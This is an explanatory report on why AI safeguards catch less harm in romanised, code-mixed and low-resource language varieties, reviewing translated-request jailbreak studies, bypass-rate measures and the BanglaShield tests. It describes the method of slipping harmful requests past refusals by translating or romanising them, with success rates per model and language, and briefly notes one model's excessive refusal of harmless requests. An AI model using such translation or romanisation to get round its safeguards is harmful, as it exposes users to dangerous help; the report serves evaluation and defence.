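# Unequal AI safety protection for speakers of code-mixed and low-resource language varieties

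## Languages, mixed writing and the safeguards in AI systems

Chatbots and the systems that screen online posts have safeguards, which are measures meant to stop an AI system from giving or passing on harmful content. A safeguard may be a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests, or a separate filter. Developers train and test most safeguards on standard English and a few other languages with plenty of digital text. But people in much of the world mix two languages in one message, write Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters, or use a language for which hardly any suitable data exists. A safeguard that works well in English may miss harmful content in these messages or block harmless ones. The word "variety" here means any form of a language that a community uses, whether a whole language, a dialect, an informal register or a mixed form.

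### Code-mixing and romanisation

Code-mixing means using two languages within one sentence or message. Romanisation means writing in Latin letters a language that has another script. The two often come together, as in Hinglish, the everyday mixture of Hindi and English. Here is one sentence in four forms:

| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| English | My friend is waiting outside. |
| Hindi in its own script, Devanagari | मेरा दोस्त बाहर इंतज़ार कर रहा है। |
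| Romanised Hindi | Mera dost bahar intezaar kar raha hai. |
| Hinglish | Mera friend bahar wait kar raha hai. |

The romanised sentence contains no English, so a reader who knows only English cannot understand it. The Hinglish sentence replaces *dost* and *intezaar* with "friend" and "wait" but keeps Hindi word order and verb endings. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era*, a survey by Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues (2026), explains that linguists call the language that supplies the grammatical frame the matrix language (here Hindi) and the one that supplies some of the words the embedded language (here English). Mixing follows rules. One that linguists have proposed bars a switch between the root of a word and a grammatical ending. The Hinglish sentence fits this rule because "wait" takes no Hindi ending and the Hindi verb *kar* ("do") carries the grammar instead. Strictly,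 code-switching is a change of language between sentences and code-mixing is a change within one, but many authors use the terms interchangeably.

Arabic speakers also have a way of writing in Latin letters, called Arabizi, a blend of the Arabic words for "Arabic" and "English". Writers use digits for Arabic consonants that have no Latin letter, often choosing them by shape. The digit 3 stands for ع, which resembles its mirror image, and 7 stands for ح. The word for "my love" can be written *7abibi*, *7bibi*, *7abebe* or *7bbi*, because each writer decides which vowels to include and how to spell them. Keleg, Ben Abdallah and colleagues (2026), in *Romanized Arabic Across Dialects*, cite a count of 69 different spellings of the phrase for "God willing" in one collection of Algerian comments. One spelling can also stand for two words. *Matar* may mean "airport" or "rain", because the Latin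 spelling drops a difference in vowel length that the Arabic script records.

Schools do not teach these spellings, and most languages of India have no conventional spelling in Latin letters (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification*, 2025), so people write what they hear. *LipiMix* (2026), a project that turns romanised Nepali mixed with English back into Devanagari, relies on a list of 92,762 spellings for 15,651 words, about six per word. One of its example comments begins "Ekdam few manxe haru matrw extra hunxan" ("only a very few people are extra"), where *x* stands for a *chh* sound. The spellings do follow some patterns. In the Algerian comments, writers spelled the *sh* sound the French way, as *ch*, roughly ten times as often as they wrote *sh*. Software can easily tell Hindi and Urdu apart by their scripts, but the two look much alike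 once romanised.

Speakers of Urdu, Hindi, Bangla and Arabic began typing in Latin letters because early phones and computers came with keyboards and software for English, as *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025) recounts. Arabic keyboards are now easy to get, but many people still prefer Latin letters. In a survey by Keleg and colleagues, the most common reasons for using Arabizi, Arabic written in Latin letters, were that it is faster to type and avoids switching keyboards when mixing languages. Some respondents mentioned Arabs abroad who cannot read the Arabic script. Others disliked Arabizi and worried about its effect on Arabic. Across the five countries compared, more respondents said their use had fallen than said it had risen, and ten Egyptians had stopped using it. The survey is a good guide to how much habits differ, but not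 to how common Arabizi is in any country, because its 189 respondents came through social media and researchers' mailing lists.

The evidence on frequency is better for India. Sharma, Meesala and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gap*, put the number of Indians who use romanised text with digital systems in the hundreds of millions. Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Script Gap*, examined WhatsApp messages that pregnant women, mothers and carers had sent to one maternal-health organisation. In their sample, 702 of 860 Hindi messages and 383 of 523 messages in Telugu, a language of southern India, were in Latin letters. Native script was more common in Kannada, Marathi and Nepali, so the finding for Hindi does not necessarily apply to neighbouring languages. Mixing also seems to be growing. *Modeling Romanized Hindi and Bengali* (2025) cites a study of Indian Twitter users in which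 the share preferring Hinglish rose from 44.9% in 2014 to 56.3% after 2020. Although romanised text is so widely used, three common tests of models' multilingual ability contain none, according to Sharma and colleagues.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little digital text and few labelled datasets, in which each item has been marked, for example, as harmful or harmless. Researchers use the term loosely. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of computational linguistics papers and found it applied to 1,073 languages, with anywhere from a few hundred speakers to more than a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a close reading of 150 papers, found that definitions were based on a community's social and political position, the people and equipment it can draw on, the existing data and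 tools, and how much say speakers have in what developers build. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data.

Bangla, also called Bengali, has about 250 million speakers but little text on the web. *BanglaShield* (Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues, 2026) describes how people write it in its own script, in Latin letters, and mixed with English, Hindi or Urdu. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) puts its share of web content below 0.5%. English was the language of 49.5% of websites in August 2026, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. Language models learn largely from text that developers collect from the web, so a community's share of the training data depends on how much it has published there in a form that software can collect.

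To measure the difference, Massoud and Ahmadi scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the text collections, models, tests, grammars, dictionaries and translated texts available in each. The correlation between score and number of speakers was 0.456, where 1 would mean that the two rankings match exactly and 0 that they are unrelated. Basque and Welsh score high for their size because institutions and communities have worked on them. Malay, with some 250 million speakers on a broad count, scores only 24, mainly because researchers file most of the relevant data under Indonesian. Nearly three-quarters of the languages score below 10, and only 210 appear in any of the nine multilingual tests that the index counts. For the others, those tests cannot confirm a developer's claim that a model "supports" the language.

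The index merges the scripts of a language under one code, so romanised Hindi has no score separate from Hindi in Devanagari. This matters for mixed writing because a person can speak a language with a good deal of data but write it in a variety with very little.

A language model processes text as tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list that its developers create before training. A common English word usually makes one token, while a word in a script or spelling that was rare in the developers' material breaks into several. Roy and Roy give the example of the programming message "list index out of range", which takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bangla. Small fragments carry little meaning, so a model needs more examples to learn from them, and it has fewer for Bangla. Roy and Roy compare about 30 billion Bangla tokens in one large collection of Indian-language text with roughly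 2 trillion English tokens in another collection. The collections differ, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of scale. Romanised text suits token lists built around English because it uses Latin letters, as Gupta and colleagues note. However, a word with six romanised spellings may be split in six different ways.

### Where the safeguards sit

Safety training is the earliest safeguard, applied before the model reaches users. A model first learns to predict the next token from a vast quantity of text, which makes it fluent but gives it no reliable tendency to refuse requests. Developers then train it on example requests with suitable answers, including refusals, and adjust it according to ratings that people or other models give its answers. The resulting tendency to refuse harmful requests extends to a new request only to the extent that the model processes it like the requests in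 the examples. If nearly all the examples were in English, whether the model refuses a harmful request in romanised Bangla depends on how much of the training carries over.

When someone uses the system, their message may go first to a guard model, a separate and often smaller model that labels the request as safe or unsafe before the main model answers. Kabir and colleagues call guard models a standard component of deployed systems. Guard models' training data comes mostly from English and a few other high-resource languages, and developers often rely on machine translation for the rest. If the request passes, the main model writes its answer, which a guard model may also check. WildGuard, for example, separately labels whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal. Checking the answer gives the operator a second chance to catch harmful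 content, but this check is weaker when the answer is in the same language variety that caused the first check to fail.

The last safeguard is human moderation. Moderators mainly review content that a filter has flagged or a user has reported, and they also hear appeals. On a social platform, which may have no chatbot, the filter and the moderators can be the only safeguards. Moderators see a small part of the traffic, so a threat in Hinglish that the filter misses may never reach them unless someone reports it. They may also be unable to read the Hinglish they do receive, such as a joke that the filter has flagged.

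Companies combine these layers in different ways, and some leave layers out. Testing a model on its own therefore reveals little about a finished product with filters, and testing only a guard model does not show how the main model would have answered.

### The two errors

A safeguard can fail in two directions. Under-protection is a failure to catch harm. In a chatbot it takes the form of harmful compliance, an answer that gives the harmful help requested, and researchers often call its share of harmful test requests the attack success rate. In a filter it means passing harmful content. The opposite error is over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request, and over-flagging when a filter labels harmless speech as harmful. (A model may also deflect, neither helping nor refusing, usually because it did not understand the request.)

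Suppose that 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests go through each of four filters, with these invented results:

| Filter | Harmful requests let through | Harmless requests blocked | Right decisions out of 200 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0.67 |
| Blocks nothing | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Filter A | 20 | 10 | 170 | 0.84 |
| Filter B | 50 | 5 | 145 | 0.65 |

A filter that blocks everything scores perfectly when tested only on harmful requests, and so does a filter that blocks nothing when tested only on harmless ones. Here, both filters would make the right decision only half the time, but that is because harmful and harmless requests are equally common. If one request in a hundred were harmful, the filter that blocks nothing would be right 99% of the time.

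If A is the results of one product in English and B is the results of the same product in Hinglish, Hinglish speakers get better service by one measure, with 5 harmless requests blocked against 10. But they also get two and a half times as many harmful answers or posts. Real results can look like this. Kabir and colleagues had six language models label requests in Bangla script, and the models marked only 0.8% of the safe requests as unsafe while passing 47.0% of the unsafe ones as safe. The 0.8% is probably lower than it would be with a harder set of safe requests, because 576 of the 698 were product complaints reworded as questions to customer service, which hardly any filter would mark as unsafe. Harmless questions about medicines, weapons in the news or sex would be a harder test.

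Researchers often combine the two errors into one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged items that really are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the filter flags), and it runs from 0 to 1. F1 can also mislead. In the table, the filter that blocks everything scores 0.67, higher than filter B. Macro-F1, which Kabir and colleagues use, avoids this by averaging the F1 scores for each label, including "harmless". The filter that blocks everything then drops to 0.33 and filter B rises to 0.71.

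AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that a filter gives a randomly chosen harmful item a higher risk score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. AUC does not depend on the score at which the operator blocks messages. A filter can therefore rank Hinglish messages almost perfectly and still let most of the harmful ones through, if the operator set the cut-off using English messages and Hinglish messages, both harmful and harmless, get lower scores.

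## Tests that translate harmful requests

Much of the evidence that safeguards let more harm through outside English comes from one kind of test. Researchers translate a list of harmful English requests, send both versions to a model and compare how often it complies. If the translation preserves the content, a higher rate in Zulu than in English points to the language as the cause. The method takes little work because a translation program can translate one list into dozens of languages. Results vary widely. The best-known study put GPT-4's rate of harmful compliance in low-resource languages at 79%, while in a later one about a third of the model set-ups were least safe in English.

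### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, put 520 harmful instructions through Google Translate into twelve languages and sent them to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. They translated the answers back into English, and human annotators sorted them into three classes: the model engaged with the request, it refused, or the answer was unclear. The unclear class covers nonsense as well as deflection. These are the results for seven of the languages, in percent:

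| Language | Engaged | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1 | 17.1 | 29.8 |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1 | 45.2 | 11.7 |
| Hmong | 28.9 | 4.6 | 66.5 |
| Guarani | 16.0 | 18.3 | 65.8 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 80.8 | 6.0 |
| Hindi | 6.5 | 91.9 | 1.5 |
| English, untranslated | 1.0 | 99.0 | 0.0 |

The 79% figure is the success rate for a hypothetical attacker who sends each request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani and succeeds if any of the four attempts works. No single language came near that rate, and the average across the four was 35%. Pooling attempts raises any success rate. If successes in the four languages had been independent of each other, the pooled rate would have been 84%. The pooled rate is a fair measure of how much a determined English speaker with a translation program could have got out of GPT-4. But someone who speaks only Guarani can ask only in Guarani, where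 the success rate was 16%.

The gap between languages appears with or without pooling. The study's four high-resource languages, Mandarin, Arabic, Italian and Hindi, averaged 3% separately and reached 11% pooled. Later papers sometimes mix the two kinds of figure. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, compares the pooled 79% with a rate of under 15% for high-resource languages, but the 15% is an upper limit for each language separately. The like-for-like comparisons are 79% with 11% (pooled) or 35% with 3% (averaged separately).

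The low rates for Hmong and Guarani are weak evidence that the safeguards work, because GPT-4 often just named the language of the request or translated it into English. When its answer was clear, GPT-4 engaged with the request rather than refusing in 86% of cases in Hmong, 76% in Zulu and 14% in Bengali. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, also found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers more often in lower-resource languages, though only about 80% of its answers there were relevant to the request, compared with nearly 100% in high-resource languages. A model that learned more Hmong without learning to refuse in it would probably become less safe for Hmong speakers.

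The other early result comes from *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), first posted in 2023. Native speakers translated 315 English requests into nine languages, from Chinese and Italian to Swahili and Javanese. Several later studies use the resulting 3,150-item set, MultiJail. Deng and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 in two scenarios. In the "intentional" scenario, they attached an English instruction designed to defeat the safeguards. In the "unintentional" one, they sent the translated request alone. Requests in low-resource languages were about three times as likely to draw harmful content as those in high-resource languages, and *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) stresses that this held for users with no adversarial intent. The unintentional scenario is closer than the pooled 79% to the situation of someone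 writing in their own language.

### Counting only what English safeguards stop

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages. For each model, he excluded requests that it had answered harmfully in English, because translation did not cause those failures. The bypass rate is the share of the remaining requests that the model answered harmfully in translation. Suppose a model fails on 10 of 100 requests in English and 30 in translation, with 8 requests in both groups. Its raw failure rate in translation is 30%, but its bypass rate is 22 out of 90, or 24%. The ten models' average bypass rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%.

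By this definition the English rate is always zero, so translation can only make a model look worse. A model that was safer in Lao than in English would still have a bypass rate above zero, as would a model whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. If every request had a one-in-five chance of drawing harmful help in any language, a single attempt in English and a single attempt in Lao would give a bypass rate of 20%, despite there being no difference between the languages. The averages show that a safe answer in English does not reliably predict a safe answer in another language, but they do not measure the gap between English and other languages.

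Conditioning also makes it hard to say which model is best. Take two invented models and 100 requests:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers in English | 100 | 60 |
| Of those, harmful answers in translation | 30 (30%) | 15 (25%) |
| Harmful answers in translation to the 60 requests that both answered safely in English | 10 (17%) | 15 (25%) |

B has the lower bypass rate when each model is scored on its own list of requests. But B's list leaves out 40 requests, probably the hardest ones, because B failed on them in English. On the requests that both lists share, A does better, even though neither model's answers have changed. Something similar happened in Migone's data. He compared three ways of conditioning that should estimate the same quantity, and nine of the ten models changed rank between them. A company choosing a model for users in Laos could not safely rely on such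 a ranking.

The risk was concentrated in certain language families, which were largely the same for all ten models. The quality of the machine translation followed a similar pattern. A translation program may produce repetitive or garbled text in a language it handles badly, and a model may fail to recognise a harmful request in such text, or may ramble in reply. The similar ranking of languages across models could therefore reflect the translation program as much as the safeguards. The rankings also differed between models, and those differences remained after every control that Migone applied. If all ten models received the same text, bad translation alone can hardly explain those differences.

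### Separating the model, the language and the request

Repeating each request is one way to deal with answers that vary. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, sent every MultiJail item ten times to 61 model configurations and collected 1.9 million answers. The configurations cover 16 models, mostly smaller and cheaper ones, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each tested at up to four randomness settings. GPT-5.2 graded the answers.

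Zhang and colleagues, a group at Stanford University, wanted to know why a given answer was unsafe. They borrowed item response theory from educational testing, where examiners use it to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Here the pupil is a model configuration, and the question is a harmful request that it should answer safely:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

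The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 for an input of 0, and higher values for positive inputs. The other terms are:

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| θ | The model's general ability to answer safely |
| δ | How far that ability rises or falls in this language |
| β | How hard the request is to answer safely in English |
| γ | The difficulty that the language adds to all requests |
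| τ | The further difficulty of this one request in this one language |
| α | How sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |

Suppose a hypothetical model has θ = 2, an English request has α = 1, and all the other terms are zero, as γ, δ and τ always are for English. The probability of a safe answer is σ(2), or 0.88. If the request is translated into a language with γ = 0.3 and the translation adds no special difficulty, the probability is σ(1.7), or 0.85. If the request also has τ = 1.2 in that language, the probability drops to σ(0.5), or 0.62. The model would then give about 38 unsafe answers in 100 attempts, compared with 12 in English, and most of the increase would come from τ, the difficulty specific to that request in that language. With α = 2, the same change would lower the probability from 0.98 to 0.73.

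A rate of harmful compliance cannot distinguish these causes, because δ = −1.5 would produce exactly the same 0.62. They can be distinguished because many models answer the same requests. If one model does badly on everything in Bengali, the effect appears in δ. If all models do somewhat worse on everything in Bengali, it appears in γ, and if they all do badly on one request that they handle well in English, it appears in τ. To avoid confusing γ with τ, Zhang and colleagues chose 40 requests whose difficulty changed least between languages and held τ close to zero for those. Including τ raised the AUC for separating safe from unsafe answers from 0.89 to 0.94 on answers the statistical model had not seen. However, τ is still a residual, and a high value may come from a bad translation, a cultural mismatch or a real gap in the safety training.

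#### Models that were least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Anthropic's Claude. The OpenAI models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the earlier studies.

The count of 22 includes some models more than once, at different settings. Counted by model, it is 6 out of 16. The DeepSeek configurations had unsafe rates of only about 3% across all languages, so the order of their languages matters less in practice. Grok's reversal is large, with 22.0% of its English answers unsafe against 12.3% in Bengali. In the versions that do not reason before answering, the figures were 35.4% and 18.8%. Grok makes up a quarter of the configurations and has the highest rates, so it is the main reason English ranked as the least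 safe language overall.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis on XSafety, a second set of translated requests, with one attempt per request. Again, 22 configurations were least safe in English, this time out of 53. Eight OpenAI configurations were new to this group, and eight Grok configurations were no longer in it. The reversal therefore seems solid, but which models show it depends partly on the requests.

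They have no account of what causes it. One possibility is that requests first written in English work better in English. That would not explain why the reversal appears in some companies' models and not others, though XSafety, being translated too, cannot rule it out. The companies may also have trained for different balances between helpfulness and refusal. (Studies that look inside models, the subject of a later section, may be able to settle this.)

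#### Did the models understand the requests?

A model that does not understand Javanese may look safe in Javanese, as GPT-4 did in Hmong. Zhang and colleagues checked Grok, the only family in which they saw signs of this. They had a smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, mark each answer as genuine or as a failure to understand the language, and then recalculated the rates without the failures:

| Language | Answers showing incomprehension | Unsafe rate before | Unsafe rate after |
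|---|---|---|---|
| Javanese | 4.0% | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| Swahili | 1.8% | 14.7% | 15.0% |
| Bengali | 0.7% | 12.3% | 12.5% |
| English | 0.6% | 22.0% | 22.3% |

Across the three low-resource languages, 2.2% of responses showed incomprehension. Excluding them changed every rate by less than one percentage point, and the English rate stayed at least six points above the others. These responses therefore do not explain the reversal in Grok, but partial understanding still might, because GPT-4.1-mini was instructed to class every refusal of a harmful request as genuine. If a model refused a Javanese request only because it recognised one alarming word, that refusal would still count as genuine.

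The finding may not extend to other models and languages either. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), human annotators labelled whether six models had understood translated requests in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. In settings where comprehension was low, much of the apparent safety was a failure to engage with the request.

#### How much the translations matter

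Zhang and colleagues had native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 of the MultiJail translations. The raters found 40 poor or unintelligible and another 66 noticeably flawed, together 11% of those rated, although native speakers were supposed to have produced the translations. Translation quality still accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, and for most requests a slightly better or worse translation made almost no difference to safety.

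Serious translation errors did matter, and they appear among the most extreme values of τ. One English request asks about starting a car without its key. The Bengali version asks how to warm a car up, and the machine judge graded 57% of the answers to it as unsafe. This request accounts for seven of the nine highest τ values in the study, each in a different language. Theft also has the highest average τ of any harm category among the extreme cases, and this one badly translated sentence may explain much of that result. In another item, the Bengali translation changed "drugs" to "medicine", which turned a question about drug dealing into one about pharmaceuticals.

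Some of the requests were not clearly harmful even in English. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the wording of the 315 original requests, and it rated 45 of them mostly or wholly harmless. One is a request for help stopping criminals from using the writer's credit card details. A model does nothing wrong by answering this helpfully, but it gets credit for safety if it refuses.

The average also does not show that answers in low-resource languages changed more often between the ten attempts. Excluding the 40 anchor requests, 44% of requests were harder to answer safely in Javanese than predicted from their difficulty in English and the general effect of the language. The figure was 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in the other seven languages. A Javanese speaker may therefore see unexpected failures on particular subjects, even if the model fails less often overall in Javanese than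 in English.

### A small probe in September 2026

Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, designed a test that a student could run on a laptop in about two hours. He sampled 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard English test set, machine-translated them into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, and sent them to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. He then dropped 25 requests about copyright after finding that they measured the model's ability, since it could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba. On the remaining 75, the model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 in 375 attempts (9.3%) in the other languages.

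| Language | Unsafe answers out of 75 |
|---|---|
| English | 0 |
| Tagalog | 5 |
| Hindi | 7 |
| Yoruba | 7 |
| Swahili | 8 |
| Bengali | 8 |

Of the 35 failures, 24 came from the 25 requests that include background text and 11 from the 50 plain requests. Gaikwad calculates that a difference this large between English and the other languages would arise by chance about once in 770 trials. This overstates the evidence, because the 375 attempts are 75 requests in five translations each, and a request that gets through in Hindi may well get through in Bengali too.

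The grader is a bigger worry, because Llama-Guard-3-1B is a very small guard model and nobody checked its labels outside English. If it wrongly marked one safe answer in eleven as unsafe in the five languages and none in English, those errors alone would produce the whole result. It could also have missed harmful answers. Gaikwad acknowledges this and points to the Yoruba result, where six of the seven unsafe answers come from the requests with background text and no Yoruba speaker has read them. He calls the experiment an existence proof. Until someone has read the 35 answers, it is better treated as a reason to run a fuller test.

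### Why the rates differ

Gaikwad suggests that the gap between his 9.3% and the 79% reported in 2023 is consistent with two more years of multilingual safety training. There has probably been progress, but these two figures can't be used to measure it because one is pooled over languages, the other is an average, and the models, requests, languages and graders all differ.

Measured compliance rates for the same model and language can differ widely between studies. In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Yoruba. They used 572 translated requests, translated the answers back into English and graded them with the guard model WildGuard. The compliance rate was 82.9%, compared with 9.3% in Gaikwad's test, so changes in the requests and the grading can move a result by more than seventy percentage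 points. Part of such a difference may come from what each study counts as a failure. Yong and colleagues kept unclear answers in the total, which gives 29% for Hmong, while leaving them out gives 86%. Zhang and colleagues treat incoherent answers as missing. If a grader counted every answer except a refusal as compliance, a model that gave incoherent answers would get a high rate.

Translating the answers before grading adds another source of error. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) includes a check of this kind, in which two sets of harm labels for the same 163 answers to Igbo requests agreed only 72% of the time. (Machine judges come up again with the tests written for African languages.)

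The choice of model can also determine whether a test finds a serious safety gap in a language, even when everything else is equal. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared open models on translated requests. In Bengali, the rates of harmful compliance were 0% for two models, 9.8% for a large Llama model and 15.5% for Olmo. One of the models at 0%, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, also refused many harmless requests in every language, so its score partly reflects excessive refusal.

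The amount of data in a language does not reliably predict the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a group of government AI safety institutes, led by Singapore's, translated more than 6,000 requests into ten languages. Their report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), uses the human judgement where it conflicts with the machine judge's. In the part on deliberate attacks, Japanese and Korean did particularly badly alongside Kiswahili, even though Japanese and Korean have plenty of digital text. Only about half the answers in these languages were acceptable for at least one of the two models. The two models' results in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 percentage points.

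Translation errors can make models look either more or less safe than they are. In MultiJail, the worst errors made models look less safe. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026), a study of four languages, found that bad machine translation made them look safer. With human translations, the success rate of attacks rose by 28.6% in isiXhosa and 30.6% in isiZulu. The study also concludes that simply translating a harmful request no longer gets past the safeguards of the models it covers, which include GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Migone's lowest average, 21.9%, suggests otherwise, at least for his models and measure. The evidence supports the claim that safety in English often fails to carry over to other languages, but it doesn't support a single figure for how often this happens or a rule that the language with the least data is always the least safe.

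### What translation leaves out

A translated test shows fairly well what happens when an English speaker runs a harmful request through a translation program, but it shows less well what happens when a Bengali speaker types one. Translation programs normally produce the standard written language in its own script, and the Bengali in MultiJail is in Bengali script. Many Hindi speakers type in Latin letters, so a model could pass a test in Devanagari and still respond unsafely when they write as usual. According to Gaikwad, translation tends to lose slang, local euphemisms, religious and political references, and code-mixing.

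The translated requests also keep the subjects of the English list. Native speakers examined 30 MultiJail requests that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ, and found something that did not carry over in 12 of them. One asks for a person's Social Security number, an American identifier that has no equivalent in some countries. In five of the 12, the translation also sounded less threatening or less specific than the English, or differed in formality. Any harm that the English-speaking compilers didn't think of will be missing from all the translations. Mustafa and Wu, in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, reviewed 37 sets of tests published between 2019 and 2026 and found that the tests often miss both variation within a language and harms specific to a culture.

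Gaikwad expects failure rates to rise once prompts are fully adapted to local use, so he treats his own figures as a lower bound. This is plausible, but the translated tests alone don't establish it. Spelling or slang that keeps a safeguard from detecting a harmful request may also keep the model from understanding the request well enough to give harmful help. Requests written by local people can test whether failure rates do rise.

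## Tests that change only how a request is written

When a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Bangla, the cause may be the language, the translation or the subject. Researchers narrow this down with paired tests, in which they keep the request in one language and change only its script, or replace some of its words with words from another language. If the model's answers change, the written form is the likely cause. These tests show that romanisation often does more damage than code-mixing, and that a drop in harmful answers can just mean that the model could not read the request.

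### Bangla in three written forms

The most detailed evidence comes from Kabir and colleagues, who built a set of test prompts and a classifier, both called BanglaShield. They took 10,245 Bangla prompts from six public datasets and set aside 2,049 as a test set. Each test item exists in Bangla script, in Latin letters and in a code-mixed form. A translation model, instructed to change only the script, respelled every prompt in Latin letters. To make the code-mixed form, a program translated the whole prompt into English (60% of prompts), Hindi (25%) or Urdu (15%), matched the translated words to the original ones, and swapped about 40% of the translated words into the original prompt.

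The mixed prompts are cruder than what people write, because the program ignores grammar. In one harmless prompt about a customer who wants to ask a seller for help, the program replaced the Bangla word for "help" with the English word "for". The inserted words also keep their own script, so a prompt mixed with English is mostly in Bangla letters, with a few words in Latin letters. The test doesn't cover people who type Bangla and English together entirely in Latin letters.

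Every prompt has one of four labels. Safe prompts contain no harmful request. Offensive ones insult or discriminate without asking for harmful help, Harmful ones ask for help with lower or medium risk, and Severe ones ask for high-risk help. The test set has 698 Safe prompts and 1,351 in the other three classes. The unsafe-as-safe rate is the share of those 1,351 that a system labels Safe, and so the share that it would let through as a filter. Kabir and colleagues measured it for six language models, three guard models and their own classifier (all figures in percent):

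| System | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Romanised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 47.4 | 47.3 | 49.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 50.2 | 46.8 | 60.7 |
| Command A+ | 49.2 | 57.9 | 87.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.8 | 55.5 | 61.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 54.4 |
| TigerLLM (specialised in Bangla) | 47.6 | 49.6 | 67.4 |
| **Average of the six language models** | **47.0** | **49.1** | **63.4** |
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 |
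| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 |
| BanglaShield classifier | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

On average, the six language models let through about 635 of the 1,351 unsafe prompts when they were written in Bangla script and about 857 when they were written in Latin letters. Code-mixing made much less difference. Its effect on overall classification was about the same whether the inserted words were English, Hindi or Urdu, and it was no larger in heavily mixed prompts than in lightly mixed ones.

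The effect of romanisation varies widely between models. Gemma 4 and Command A+ have nearly the same rate in Bangla script, but in Latin letters Gemma 4 lets through about half of the unsafe prompts and Command A+ nearly nine in ten. A company that tested only in Bangla script would miss this difference. Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of the six in Bangla script, does worse than Gemma 4 when the text is romanised. Extra training in Bangla did not protect TigerLLM either. Gemma 4 may have had a small advantage, because the model that romanised the prompts is based on Gemma and may spell words in ways that Gemma 4 reads easily.

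Because the items are paired, they also show how often a model's label changed when the same prompt was written in a different form. Command A+ labelled 12.7% of all test items correctly in Bangla script but wrongly when romanised, and 0.7% the other way round. Random variation would produce roughly as many changes in one direction as in the other. Gemma 4's changes were nearly balanced, at 3.1% and 2.4%. None of the six models labelled more than 46% of the items correctly in all three forms.

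### How the models answered

A model can label a request wrongly and still refuse it, so Kabir and colleagues also had the six models answer the unsafe prompts. Two judge models rated whether each answer was appropriate, and a third settled disagreements. For Harmful and Severe prompts, an appropriate answer is a refusal, a safe redirection or information that only reduces harm. For Offensive prompts, it is normally a useful answer. The average share of appropriate answers was 78.3% for prompts in Bangla script, 77.0% for the code-mixed form and 68.0% for Latin letters.

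This ten-point fall does not mean that the models gave harmful help ten points more often. Harmful compliance on the Harmful and Severe prompts averaged 35.8% in Bangla script and 34.0% in Latin letters, because the models moved in opposite directions:

| Model | Harmful compliance in Bangla script (%) | Harmful compliance when romanised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 44.2 | 53.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.3 | 29.6 |
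| Llama 4 Maverick | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 37.2 | 40.5 |
| Command A+ | 32.0 | 17.8 |
| TigerLLM | 39.8 | 21.9 |

For the first four models, the average rose from 35.8% to 41.1%. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, refused a request for political misinformation in Bangla script but fulfilled the same request in Latin letters. Command A+ and TigerLLM complied far less often, but this did not reflect greater caution, since their share of appropriate answers to Offensive prompts also fell, from 71.0% to 25.2% for Command A+ and from 75.8% to 32.8% for TigerLLM. Kabir and colleagues conclude that these two models failed to understand the text. A Bangla speaker who types in Latin letters may therefore get more harmful help from one model and less help of any kind from another.

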